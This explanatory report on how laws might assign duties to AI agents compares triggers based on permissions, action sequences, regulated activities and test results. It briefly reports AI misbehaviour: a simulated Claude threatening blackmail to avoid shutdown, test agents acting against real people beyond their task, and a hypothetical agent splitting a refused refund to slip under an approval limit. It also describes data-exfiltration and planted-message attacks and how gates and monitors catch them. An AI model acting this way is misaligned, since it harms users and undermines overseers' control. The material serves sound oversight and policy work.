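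Although the tiers follow actions, Dayos assigned them to types of ticket in advance. This saves work because nobody has to assess each password reset individually, but it also means that a dangerous request can be classed as safe. An administrator can cancel a mistaken password reset, but if the request came from an impostor, the impostor may have read the employee's mail by then. Access requests carry the same risk. Dayos treats every Tier 1 action as reversible, which is true of the account settings but less clearly true of what someone does with the access. Its biweekly audit would find such a case only afterwards.

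Tier 3 works more like a limit on permissions. Dayos keeps production deployments away from the agent instead of holding each attempt for approval. It plans to reconsider specific Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. The case study shows that a company can run this arrangement, but not how many mistakes get through, because it gives no error rates for any tier.

### When the danger is in the sequence

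A gate that checks one call at a time can miss a leak that takes several calls. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. A database read is harmless, and so are many emails, but an external email sent after a database read may carry the data out of the company.

Inspecting the email can catch this if it contains fifty customer addresses in plain text. But suppose an agent at an investment bank writes "Thursday looks good" to someone outside the bank. This is an ordinary reply about lunch if the agent has just read the office calendar, but it may reveal the date of a takeover if the agent has just read a confidential file on one. Because the two emails are identical, a check that considers only the email must allow both or stop both, and stopping both would mean stopping most of the bank's correspondence.

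The alternative is to make the rule depend on what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps in a task a path, and define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity and facts about it, such as its registered purpose. P is the path so far, in which each step has a type, an input and an output. The proposed next action, s, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is a record that the organisation shares across all its agents. It includes facts such as which agents have read restricted data. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

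Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, without using P, Σ or the action's input. It returns 0 for both of the bank agent's emails.

A policy against leaks could give each data source a sensitivity score and have the software store the highest score the agent has encountered during the task. If the next action sends something outside, the policy returns that score divided by the maximum possible. On a scale of 0 to 10, with the calendar at 0 and the takeover file at 9, the same email scores 0 if the agent has read only the calendar and 0.9 if it has read the takeover file. The software then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses for a correction or human approval. Most policies need only a few stored values, so the software doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

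The shared record Σ covers leaks that involve more than one agent. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory staff and its traders apart. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates work to a trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions even though together they breach that separation. Only a record that spans both agents would show the breach.

Combining many policies can block an action that no single policy would block. The combined score is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability that the action violates at least one policy, assuming violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that current scores reflect how serious a concern is rather than how often violations happen. Their paper contains no experiments, and its reference implementation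 comes from Kyvvu, a company with which two of the three authors are affiliated.

A simple path policy would block nearly every email the shop's agent sends, because the agent usually reads an order first. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, and outbound calls are blocked once the session includes data that may not be sent externally. The shop would need an exception for emails to the customer on the order, but that exception would fail if the customer is an attacker who asks for other people's addresses. A better rule would allow the email only if every record the agent has read in the session belongs to the recipient.

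Several tests suggest that such rules catch attacks that simpler ones miss. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of agents, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval for anything except reading would have stopped 18 of those actions. A version that also held outbound calls for approval after the agent had read data would have stopped all 29. On 1,209 harmless recordings, it raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. The 11 additional actions it caught were all visits to web pages, which can carry data out in the address the agent requests. If the software treats web visits as ordinary reading, the second rule would stop no more of these attacks than the first.

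In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested a set of rules on 20 invented scenarios. Some scenarios involved a single call, while others combined individually plausible actions that became unsafe together. The full set of rules classified all 20 correctly, but performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether tools behaved as declared.

Tiffany and colleagues ran a larger test. In their system, a language model writes a policy for each task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so planted text can't influence it. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list recent transactions first, then allows a payment only to someone on that list and only for the listed amount. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the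 attacker's goal. On 212 attacks against long tasks, the policies ruled out 64.6%, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of permitted tools. The gap was narrower on short tasks, where the policies ruled out 93–95% and the tool list 83–87%.

Most of the attacks still possible involved the content of something the agent was supposed to write, such as a summary of interview feedback that turns a rejection into a strong recommendation. A fixed rule about sequences cannot detect this kind of attack. Checking each call against fixed rules took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took about two and a half minutes per long task, and the average task time rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

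### Too late or too often

Action triggers come too late to prevent a violation when a company receives only a log after the agent has acted. Kaptein and colleagues note that such a company can only detect violations, and that this may be all it can do with an agent that another firm runs. A gate that intercepts a call before it runs can stop it, provided the agent can't bypass the gate. Path rules can also act before the final step. The shop could hold the agent's attempt to open a second customer's record in one session, before it drafts an email.

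A human reviewer can still respond too late to stop an action. A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another Futurium discussion, observes that most current tools can record that someone overrode a decision, but few can show that the action was still reversible at that point. A gate solves this only if the action waits for the reviewer's answer.

Plans to undo an action are less dependable. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a copy saved before an agent's edit, they also erased any changes a colleague had made since the copy was saved. Merging the versions preserved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

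Some decisions happen too fast for a person to approve them first. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of card-fraud systems that approve or decline a payment within milliseconds. In its scheme, a system at this level of autonomy acts without approval, software blocks anything outside preset limits, and a person is informed afterwards. A lower tier includes a loan agent that gathers an applicant's details but pauses before each write to the bank's systems, so that a person can see exactly which record the step will affect and approve it. An action can trigger a duty in both cases, but the duties have to differ because the fraud system can't wait for approval.

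The other objection is that checks would come too often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence against this. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, only 0.8%, or about one in 125, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and the study considered each call separately, so it could not count harmless calls that add up to something dangerous. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often test and review work before releasing it.

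The number of approvals may be quite different at other businesses, since it evidently depends on the agent's work and on which actions the rule covers. The study's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the shop's agent sends 1,000 of those among its 12,000 daily calls, or about one in 12. In the harmless recordings that Waghmare and Sufi used, their gate would have required approval for roughly 22% of calls.

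A duty triggered by a single action can require something other than human approval, such as an automated check. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in lighter rules, but its product data supports the point, since users of its coding agent approve 97% of the requests they see. In most new sessions of that agent, an automated check now reviews each tool call, focusing on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In a test with 1,053 planted dangerous commands, the check blocked 89%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

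A refusal need not go to a person either. The system that Tiffany and colleagues built returns the refusal to the agent with an explanation, so the agent can try another way. On long tasks, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On short tasks, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, often because the blocked call was the task's whole purpose.

A workable rule might require the shop to log every refund, hold the 20 above $500 for a clerk to approve, and use software to check each email against the records the agent has read. At 30 seconds per refund, the clerk would spend ten minutes a day on approvals instead of nearly twelve hours.

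## The case for attaching duties to regulated activities

Suppose the shop's agent begins to offer customers payment in instalments. For each plan it reads the order, sends a request to the payment company and emails a confirmation, much as it does for a refund, so a gate that checks single calls would detect little new. But many countries license businesses that arrange credit for consumers. The licence can impose duties covering how the shop advertises the plan, how it handles complaints and which manager is responsible for mistakes, none of which is visible in a tool call.

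Under a regulated-activity trigger, the law names a kind of business or use, and anyone who engages in it owes the duties, whatever the technology. The duties usually start before the first transaction and last as long as the business does. They apply whether or not a particular transaction looks risky, so a regulator can tell that the shop owes them without sorting its 12,000 daily calls.

### Categories that already exist

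Much of the law needed to attach duties to regulated activities already exists. Legislatures have defined lending, insurance and recruitment, courts have settled many disputes about the limits of those definitions, and regulators have inspectors and penalties. A law about agents would first have to define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term has no legal definition and that people use it for different kinds of software. The Commission avoids having to define it by treating agents as AI systems, typically containing a general-purpose model, so the existing rules for both systems and models apply.

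Courts can also apply existing legal categories to new software. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would presumably apply if an AI agent produced the score, though the case did not involve language models.

Attaching duties to regulated activities also means that AI agents are not exempt. If human brokers needed a licence to arrange loans and agents did not, brokers would have a reason to hand the work to agents, even though an unaffordable loan would harm customers just as much.

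### The Financial Conduct Authority's statement

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms in the UK, does not plan extra regulations for AI and intends to rely on its existing frameworks. On 24 November 2026 it explained what this means for agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

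Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the activities that may require authorisation:

- payment services;
- financial promotions, which are invitations to take up a financial product;
- authorised information services;
- credit broking or intermediation, such as introducing borrowers to lenders;
- financial advice.

Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging borrowing. This is a useful first approximation, but promotions and advice are also regulated, and both can consist entirely of words. An agent with no payment credential could therefore still need a licensed firm behind it.

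Parliament sets the boundary of regulation by what a business does, so a company can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. It has to assess what its agent does for customers. The FCA can intervene when someone offers a regulated service without authorisation, and it has said it will do so if necessary.

Firms that already have a licence and their senior managers remain fully responsible for compliance, even if another company supplied the AI. According to Albu, the FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks require, both in real time and in stress situations. A bank that bought an agent and knew only its accuracy score would presumably fall short. The firm must also meet the Consumer Duty, a set of existing rules that require it to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers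 the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives.

These duties also apply when the agent belongs to the customer. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or sent from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and who would be liable if a payment went wrong.

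Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may come to need it later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes technology companies coming into scope as their systems become able to arrange borrowing, make payments or invest. A budgeting app, for example, might first explain what a personal loan is, then compare lenders in a later version, and fill in and submit the application in the one after that. Each update is small, but by the last one the company may well be broking credit.

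A product might drift into a regulated activity without any update. The FCA acknowledges that the legal questions are harder when a language model relies on personalised context. An agent that explains index funds to a stranger is giving general information, but it may be giving financial advice if it remembers the user's salary and debts and suggests putting £200 a month into a particular fund. The FCA plans to assess agent services on an ongoing basis, including how they change. This is sensible, but the company still has to notice the change first.

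Existing rules may also need to change. Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reported in March that the FCA would consider whether agents' payments required new or changed regulation. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation for such payments. It also expects the Mills Review of AI's effects on retail finance to lead the FCA to re-examine the boundary of regulation. UK payment rules rely on "strong customer authentication", usually two independent proofs of identity such as a password and a phone. That check is poorly suited to payments that software makes while the customer is asleep. Attaching a duty to an activity can therefore establish who owes it, even though the duty is still designed for a human customer.

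### How the EU AI Act classifies systems

The AI Act relies on a similar idea but looks at the use a provider intends. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how the Commission would apply this definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

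| Class | What puts a system in it | Consequence | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Practices such as harmful manipulation | Ban | 2 February 2025, with further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, Annex III | An intended use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants | Risk management, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | A role as a regulated product, or its safety component, where the product needs third-party assessment | Risk management, human oversight and other duties | 2 August 2028 |
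| Transparency | Interaction with people, or generated content | Disclosure | 2 August 2026, with some later deadlines |
| Minimal risk | Any other use | No specific duties | None |

A system can be subject to both high-risk and transparency duties. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Within each area, it covers only the listed uses, although the Commission can add to the list.

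The high-risk dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments in June. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards, which firms can follow to gain a legal presumption that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management. The EU had defined the high-risk categories but still needed years to work out what firms in them must do. Older laws on credit or employment apply in the meantime.

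A system can be classified as high-risk before anyone has used it, because the provider must assess its intended use before putting it on the market. Some organisations that deploy Annex III systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this second duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment.

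Adding a human reviewer normally doesn't change a system's risk class under the AI Act. The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which the provider built the system. A recruiter who checks every ranking an agent produces is therefore meeting an obligation that applies because the agent ranks candidates. Under Meta's Rule of Two, by contrast, human approval is one way to make a risky combination of permissions acceptable.

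Article 14 contains that obligation. The provider must build the means of oversight into the system, including its interface, so that the people responsible can:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor how it operates;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
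- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

Oversight measures under Article 14 must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Another article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires a check on each decision only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data. Two people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. For other systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, so the argument on Futurium for evidence about every consequential action goes further than the article does.

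### Agents without a single purpose

Intended purpose is easy to establish for software that only ranks job applicants. A general office agent might summarise a contract and then rank applicants, using the same model and file access. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this adaptability makes it hard to determine an agent's context of use in advance. They warn that systems with serious effects could escape the Act's main obligations if a provider's own description of its product decided whether those obligations applied.

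The Commission tries to close this gap in its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising contradicted it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

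The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents more than 150 banks, objects to this as "classification by capability" in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It argues that a provider's silence about a high-risk use shouldn't count as an intention to support it, and that the presumption should require positive evidence that the provider promotes or facilitates the use. Banks usually buy these systems, and AFME worries that they would inherit duties without access to the training data or test results they would need to comply. Banks have an obvious interest in a narrower rule, but the criticism has some merit. A test based on what a system could foreseeably do no longer depends only on activity, and for a capable general agent it might cover nearly everything on the list.

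Providers could still avoid the high-risk class by excluding such uses clearly and consistently in all their materials, perhaps without changing the software. If an employer then used the agent to rank applicants, the provider's role could pass to the employer. The exclusion could also release the original provider from its duty to help the employer, which, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing. The provider could therefore avoid both sets of obligations, leaving them with an employer that cannot inspect the model.

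An employer might not know that its office agent is being used for recruitment. A manager could paste 200 CVs into the agent and ask for the best ten, even though no one had bought, built or approved a recruitment system. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, published by the industry foundation AAIF, gives a similar example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records. AAIF advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. That review would catch the new connection to hiring records but might miss the pasted CVs, because pasting them changes only what someone asks the agent to do.

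A firm could also split a hiring agent into one module that extracts facts, another that compares them and a third that writes a recommendation, then argue that each does something minor. The Commission's draft would treat linked modules as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose and materially influence a decision about someone. AFME replies that this could cover ordinary translation or document-scanning tools. The draft leaves room for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable, but an agent that chooses its tools as it works has no fixed boundary between preparation and judgement.

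### Refunds and instalment credit

The shop's agent needs only three tools for both refunds and instalment plans: the orders database, the payment system and email. Its legal position depends on what it does with them. Suppose the shop sells in both the UK and the EU:

| The agent's task | UK financial regulation | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund a cracked kettle | Probably no authorisation | Transparency duties |
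| Email customers an advert for instalment plans | Possibly a financial promotion | Transparency duties |
| Pass an application to a lender, which decides | Possibly credit broking | Probably not high-risk, if the agent does not influence the decision |
| Use order history to decide who may pay in instalments | Possibly credit broking or lending | Probably high-risk |

The UK entries are marked "possibly" because the law exempts some retailers and some short, interest-free plans. The last EU entry follows from the Annex III category for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the draft guidelines define that assessment as covering a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or repay credit. An agent that refuses instalments to customers who have returned many orders could meet this definition, even if nobody at the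 shop thinks of this as credit scoring. The category would not apply if the shop sold kettles to companies and assessed only the companies' finances.

The third task is the hardest to classify. AFME describes a bank's assistant that gathers documents for a loan application, identifies what is missing and drafts a non-binding memo. The assistant does not score the applicant or recommend a decision, and AFME argues that it should stay outside the high-risk class. AFME suggests permissions, logs of tool calls and human approval gates to show that the assistant is separate from the credit decision. But a memo can influence a loan officer through what it includes and leaves out. If the officer nearly always follows the memo's emphasis, the claim that the assistant only does preparatory work is much weaker.

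An activity trigger can draw a distinction here that permissions and single calls cannot. This benefits customers, because a bad credit decision can harm someone even when every tool call works as designed. The trigger is much less helpful with refunds. A planted message that steals $30,000 in a day through the refund tool would not trigger credit duties, because it involves no credit, though a properly arranged instalment plan for a $60 kettle might trigger a whole regime of them. Data-protection law would still apply if the agent leaked addresses, since handling personal data is a regulated activity, but that law is not designed to stop theft from the shop.

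Some of the best-known agent failures also happened in tasks that no special regime covers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. In a separate simulation, Claude had access to a company's internal email and threatened to reveal personal information unless managers cancelled plans to shut it down. Neither running a vending machine nor reading office email is on the Annex III list.

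## The case for attaching duties to test results

People discovered the vending-machine losses and the blackmail threat by running the agents and watching what they did. No one could have predicted either from a list of permissions or the name of the business. Under a test-result trigger, the duties that apply depend on how the agent behaves when tested.

Suppose two firms each offer the shop a customer-service agent. Both agents would use the same database login, the same payment credential and the same rules about which refunds to hold. In trials, one agent gets one refund in 2,000 wrong, and the other gets one in 50 wrong. At 400 refunds a day, the better agent would make about one mistake every five days, and the worse one about eight a day. If the duties depended only on permissions, actions or the type of business, they would be the same for both agents.

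Agents with the same average competence can also differ in reliability. One might handle a complaint about a cracked kettle correctly on Monday and mishandle an identical one on Tuesday. Agents also differ in how readily they go beyond their instructions, which is the hardest difference to see from outside. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of agents' hacking skills in which the institute, a government research body, gave them internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was not part of their task. The access alone can't explain this behaviour, since most runs passed without trouble. The incident was one of several like it across the industry.

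Many human professionals must already pass tests before they can practise. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts think AI systems that prescribe drugs should meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who must study, pass tests and train before they get a licence (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Tying duties to test results also rewards better engineering. If every agent with payment access needs a clerk's approval for each refund, a firm gets no regulatory benefit from making its agent more accurate.

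### Measuring agency inside the model

Most tests of agents count how many tasks they complete. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, object that such scores mix intelligence with agency. An agent might finish a long task because it is clever or because it never gives up, and a regulator may want to treat those cases differently. Boddy and Joseph, who work at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose measuring and limiting agency itself, along three dimensions:

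- Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task in hand requires.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without supervision, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal past obstacles, changing its approach when one fails.

In the shop, a rigid agent might keep offering refunds to customers who want a replacement. A very independent agent would guess which of two orders a customer meant. If a $640 refund were refused, a persistent agent might split it into two $320 refunds, each under the $500 limit. The same persistence would be welcome if a database crashed.

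Boddy and Joseph want to read these properties from the model's internal state using linear probes. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, which here would be multi-step scenarios for each dimension. Yida Chen and colleagues had earlier used such probes to find and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

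The proposed control is an "agency slider" for each dimension. Someone sets a target between −1 and 1. One probe, the reader, scores the model's current state. Another supplies a direction, v, in which to push that state, and the software applies

h ← h + αv

where h is the list of numbers at a chosen layer and α is the strength of the push. A controller adjusts α until the reader's score approaches the target. To give the settings the same meaning in different models, an α of 1 would shift the reader's score by one standard deviation on a standard set of examples. An agent that helps run critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, while a research assistant might have more independence.

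Boddy and Joseph suggest four ways for regulators to use these measurements. Developers of high-risk agents would have to test them before release, much as carmakers run crash tests, to show that they stay controllable and within their designated limits under attack. Each industry could have its own limits, perhaps based on the AI Act's risk categories. Insurers could charge more to cover a high-agency system in a sensitive setting. Governments could also set a ceiling on agency and prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system above it.

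An agent that behaves well only for its examiners would find it harder to fool a probe of its internal state than a person who sees only its output. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the approach needs validation. A model can infer a user's age from a few sentences, whereas persistence emerges over many steps and may not correspond to any single direction in the model's state. And because the controller pushes the reader's score towards the target, a score on target doesn't establish that the agent has become less persistent. To check that, an inspector would still have to block a refund and count the workarounds the agent tries.

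### Five levels of autonomy

A less ambitious approach measures how much an agent involves its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's abilities and tools.

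They illustrate five levels with one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
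| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's views on sources and direction | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the sources and data, and asks only for passwords or sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the report alone | Reads the log or uses an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" based on these levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The issuer could be a government body such as UK AISI, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers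 and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

For the tests, Feng and colleagues suggest "assisted evaluations", which measure the least help an agent needs to reach a pass mark. Suppose the shop's agent must resolve 95% of 200 test complaints to pass. It resolves 88% alone, 93% when a person can approve or reject its proposals, and 97% when the person also answers its questions about the shop's policy. It passes only with both kinds of help, so it rates Level 3.

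That rating shows how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. The shop could still leave a Level 3 agent unattended overnight, when it would mishandle about one complaint in eight. A certificate therefore limits autonomy only if the surrounding software makes the agent wait for a person. Some rules also get stricter as autonomy rises, as in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels for agents that companies build in-house. If such a rule used the tested level, an agent that did poorly on the test would face lighter duties. It would make more sense to base the duties on the level at which the shop runs the agent, and to treat the tested level as the highest one allowed.

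Lawmakers would also have to specify a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2, while Feng and colleagues make the user a consultant at Level 3. On the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at A3 carries out consequential actions alone within set bounds, and one at A4 can also delegate to other agents. A law that covered "Level 3 and above" without naming a scale would therefore mean very different things to different developers.

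### Capability thresholds

AI developers already use test results to trigger safeguards for their own models. In their safety frameworks, they name dangerous abilities in advance, test new models for them, and commit to stronger safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. Feng and colleagues cite the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both set a threshold at the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as doing AI research and development or earning money to pay for the model's own operation.

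Thresholds are useful because developers decide how they will respond before they have a finished model to sell. Setting a threshold is harder because there is no consensus about dangerous abilities, as Stix and colleagues found. Feng and colleagues add that a pass-or-fail result can be misleading. Suppose one agent earns money alone, and another succeeds only after a user clicks "approve". Only the first crosses the threshold, yet the risks are similar because a single click is easy to get. A test that recorded how much help each agent needed would show this similarity.

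These thresholds concern severe risks from the underlying model. For ordinary harms, such as the shop's wrongful refunds, the relevant evidence is the agent's record in its actual job.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is using such a record to decide how closely doctors must supervise an AI system. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app prescribes acne treatments to adults. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, enter their health information and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that it can choose only from preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin. Patients with severe acne go to a human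 doctor.

The doctor's role shrinks in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to the 500th, or about 500 more | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The second stage covers the first 500 prescriptions according to Sunil, but roughly the next 500 patients according to KSL.

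The duty comes from a regulated activity, since Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The state then relaxes that duty based on Nolla's track record, part of which predates the launch. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and the company puts clinicians' agreement with its recommendations in real cases at over 96%. During the pilot, Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and any observed outcomes.

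It is less clear what would stop supervision from relaxing. ASCO AI in Oncology, KSL and Sunil all define the stages by numbers of patients or prescriptions, and none mentions a maximum error rate for advancing. A hundred patients count the same toward the next stage whether the system needed many corrections or none, so a rule based on test results ought to specify how many corrections are too many.

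The samples are also small. Even if all of the first 100 prescriptions are right, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients, and about a 40% chance among the first 500. The 10,000 earlier cases would almost certainly include it, provided they resembled the app's real patients. Utah can tolerate this uncertainty mainly because the treatments are creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, and the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

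An earlier Utah pilot handled one part of this better. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own, so a good record with blood-pressure pills did not exempt diabetes drugs from these checks. After the first 250, reviewers would sample about 10% of renewals.

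Even so, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot in April. The reply, in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter. Nolla and the state involved the board before launching the acne pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke raised a still unresolved legal question with ASCO AI in Oncology. The app might count as a medical device that needs federal review, and a state can waive only its own rules.

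### When test results expire

The main objection to this trigger is that a test result describes one agent with particular tools in a particular setting. New connections can make both a test result and an assessment of permissions out of date. A new underlying model can also make a test result out of date, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

Feng and colleagues accept this and build it into their certificates. Changing the agent's technical specifications or surroundings can invalidate its certificate, because the change can affect when the agent turns to its user. Their examples include adding a tool that can alter a database and moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to resubmit the agent, although a minor update could go through a faster review.

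Utah's contract has a similar limit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the service in Nolla's written proposal. All the parties must sign a written approval for any change to the proposal. The limit could matter soon, since Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Success with acne creams in adults would be weak evidence for either expansion. The agreement also provides for outside auditors to check the results, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

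Expiry dates and repeat tests address much of the objection, but a full test for each change might take longer than the change itself. Developers might then delay useful security fixes or describe large changes as minor. A regulator could reduce the time spent on testing by requiring a full test only when the model, the tools or the type of user changes, and a short standard test after other changes.

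Tests before deployment also have limits that a renewal date cannot fix. Testers cannot anticipate every situation or attack, and an agent may behave differently when it has real customers. Observation after launch can fill some of these gaps, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

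Testing is most convincing where cases are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, as at the shop. The shop could keep a file of old complaints, with some planted messages among them, and test the agent on it after each significant change. A clerk would approve every refund until the agent passed. An agent with a perfect score on 500 complaints could still have an error rate of 0.6%, or more than two wrongful refunds a day. To be reasonably confident that the agent gets fewer than one refund in 2,000 wrong, the shop would need to test it on about 6,000 complaints without a mistake.

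## The case for combining triggers

A rule could use permissions to decide which agents it covers, actions to decide when a person steps in, and test results to tighten or loosen both criteria. Test results alone are not enough. An agent that handles 6,000 test complaints without a mistake has earned some trust with refunds, but that record doesn't show how it would handle a payroll database someone might connect next month, or which of today's 400 refunds a clerk should check.

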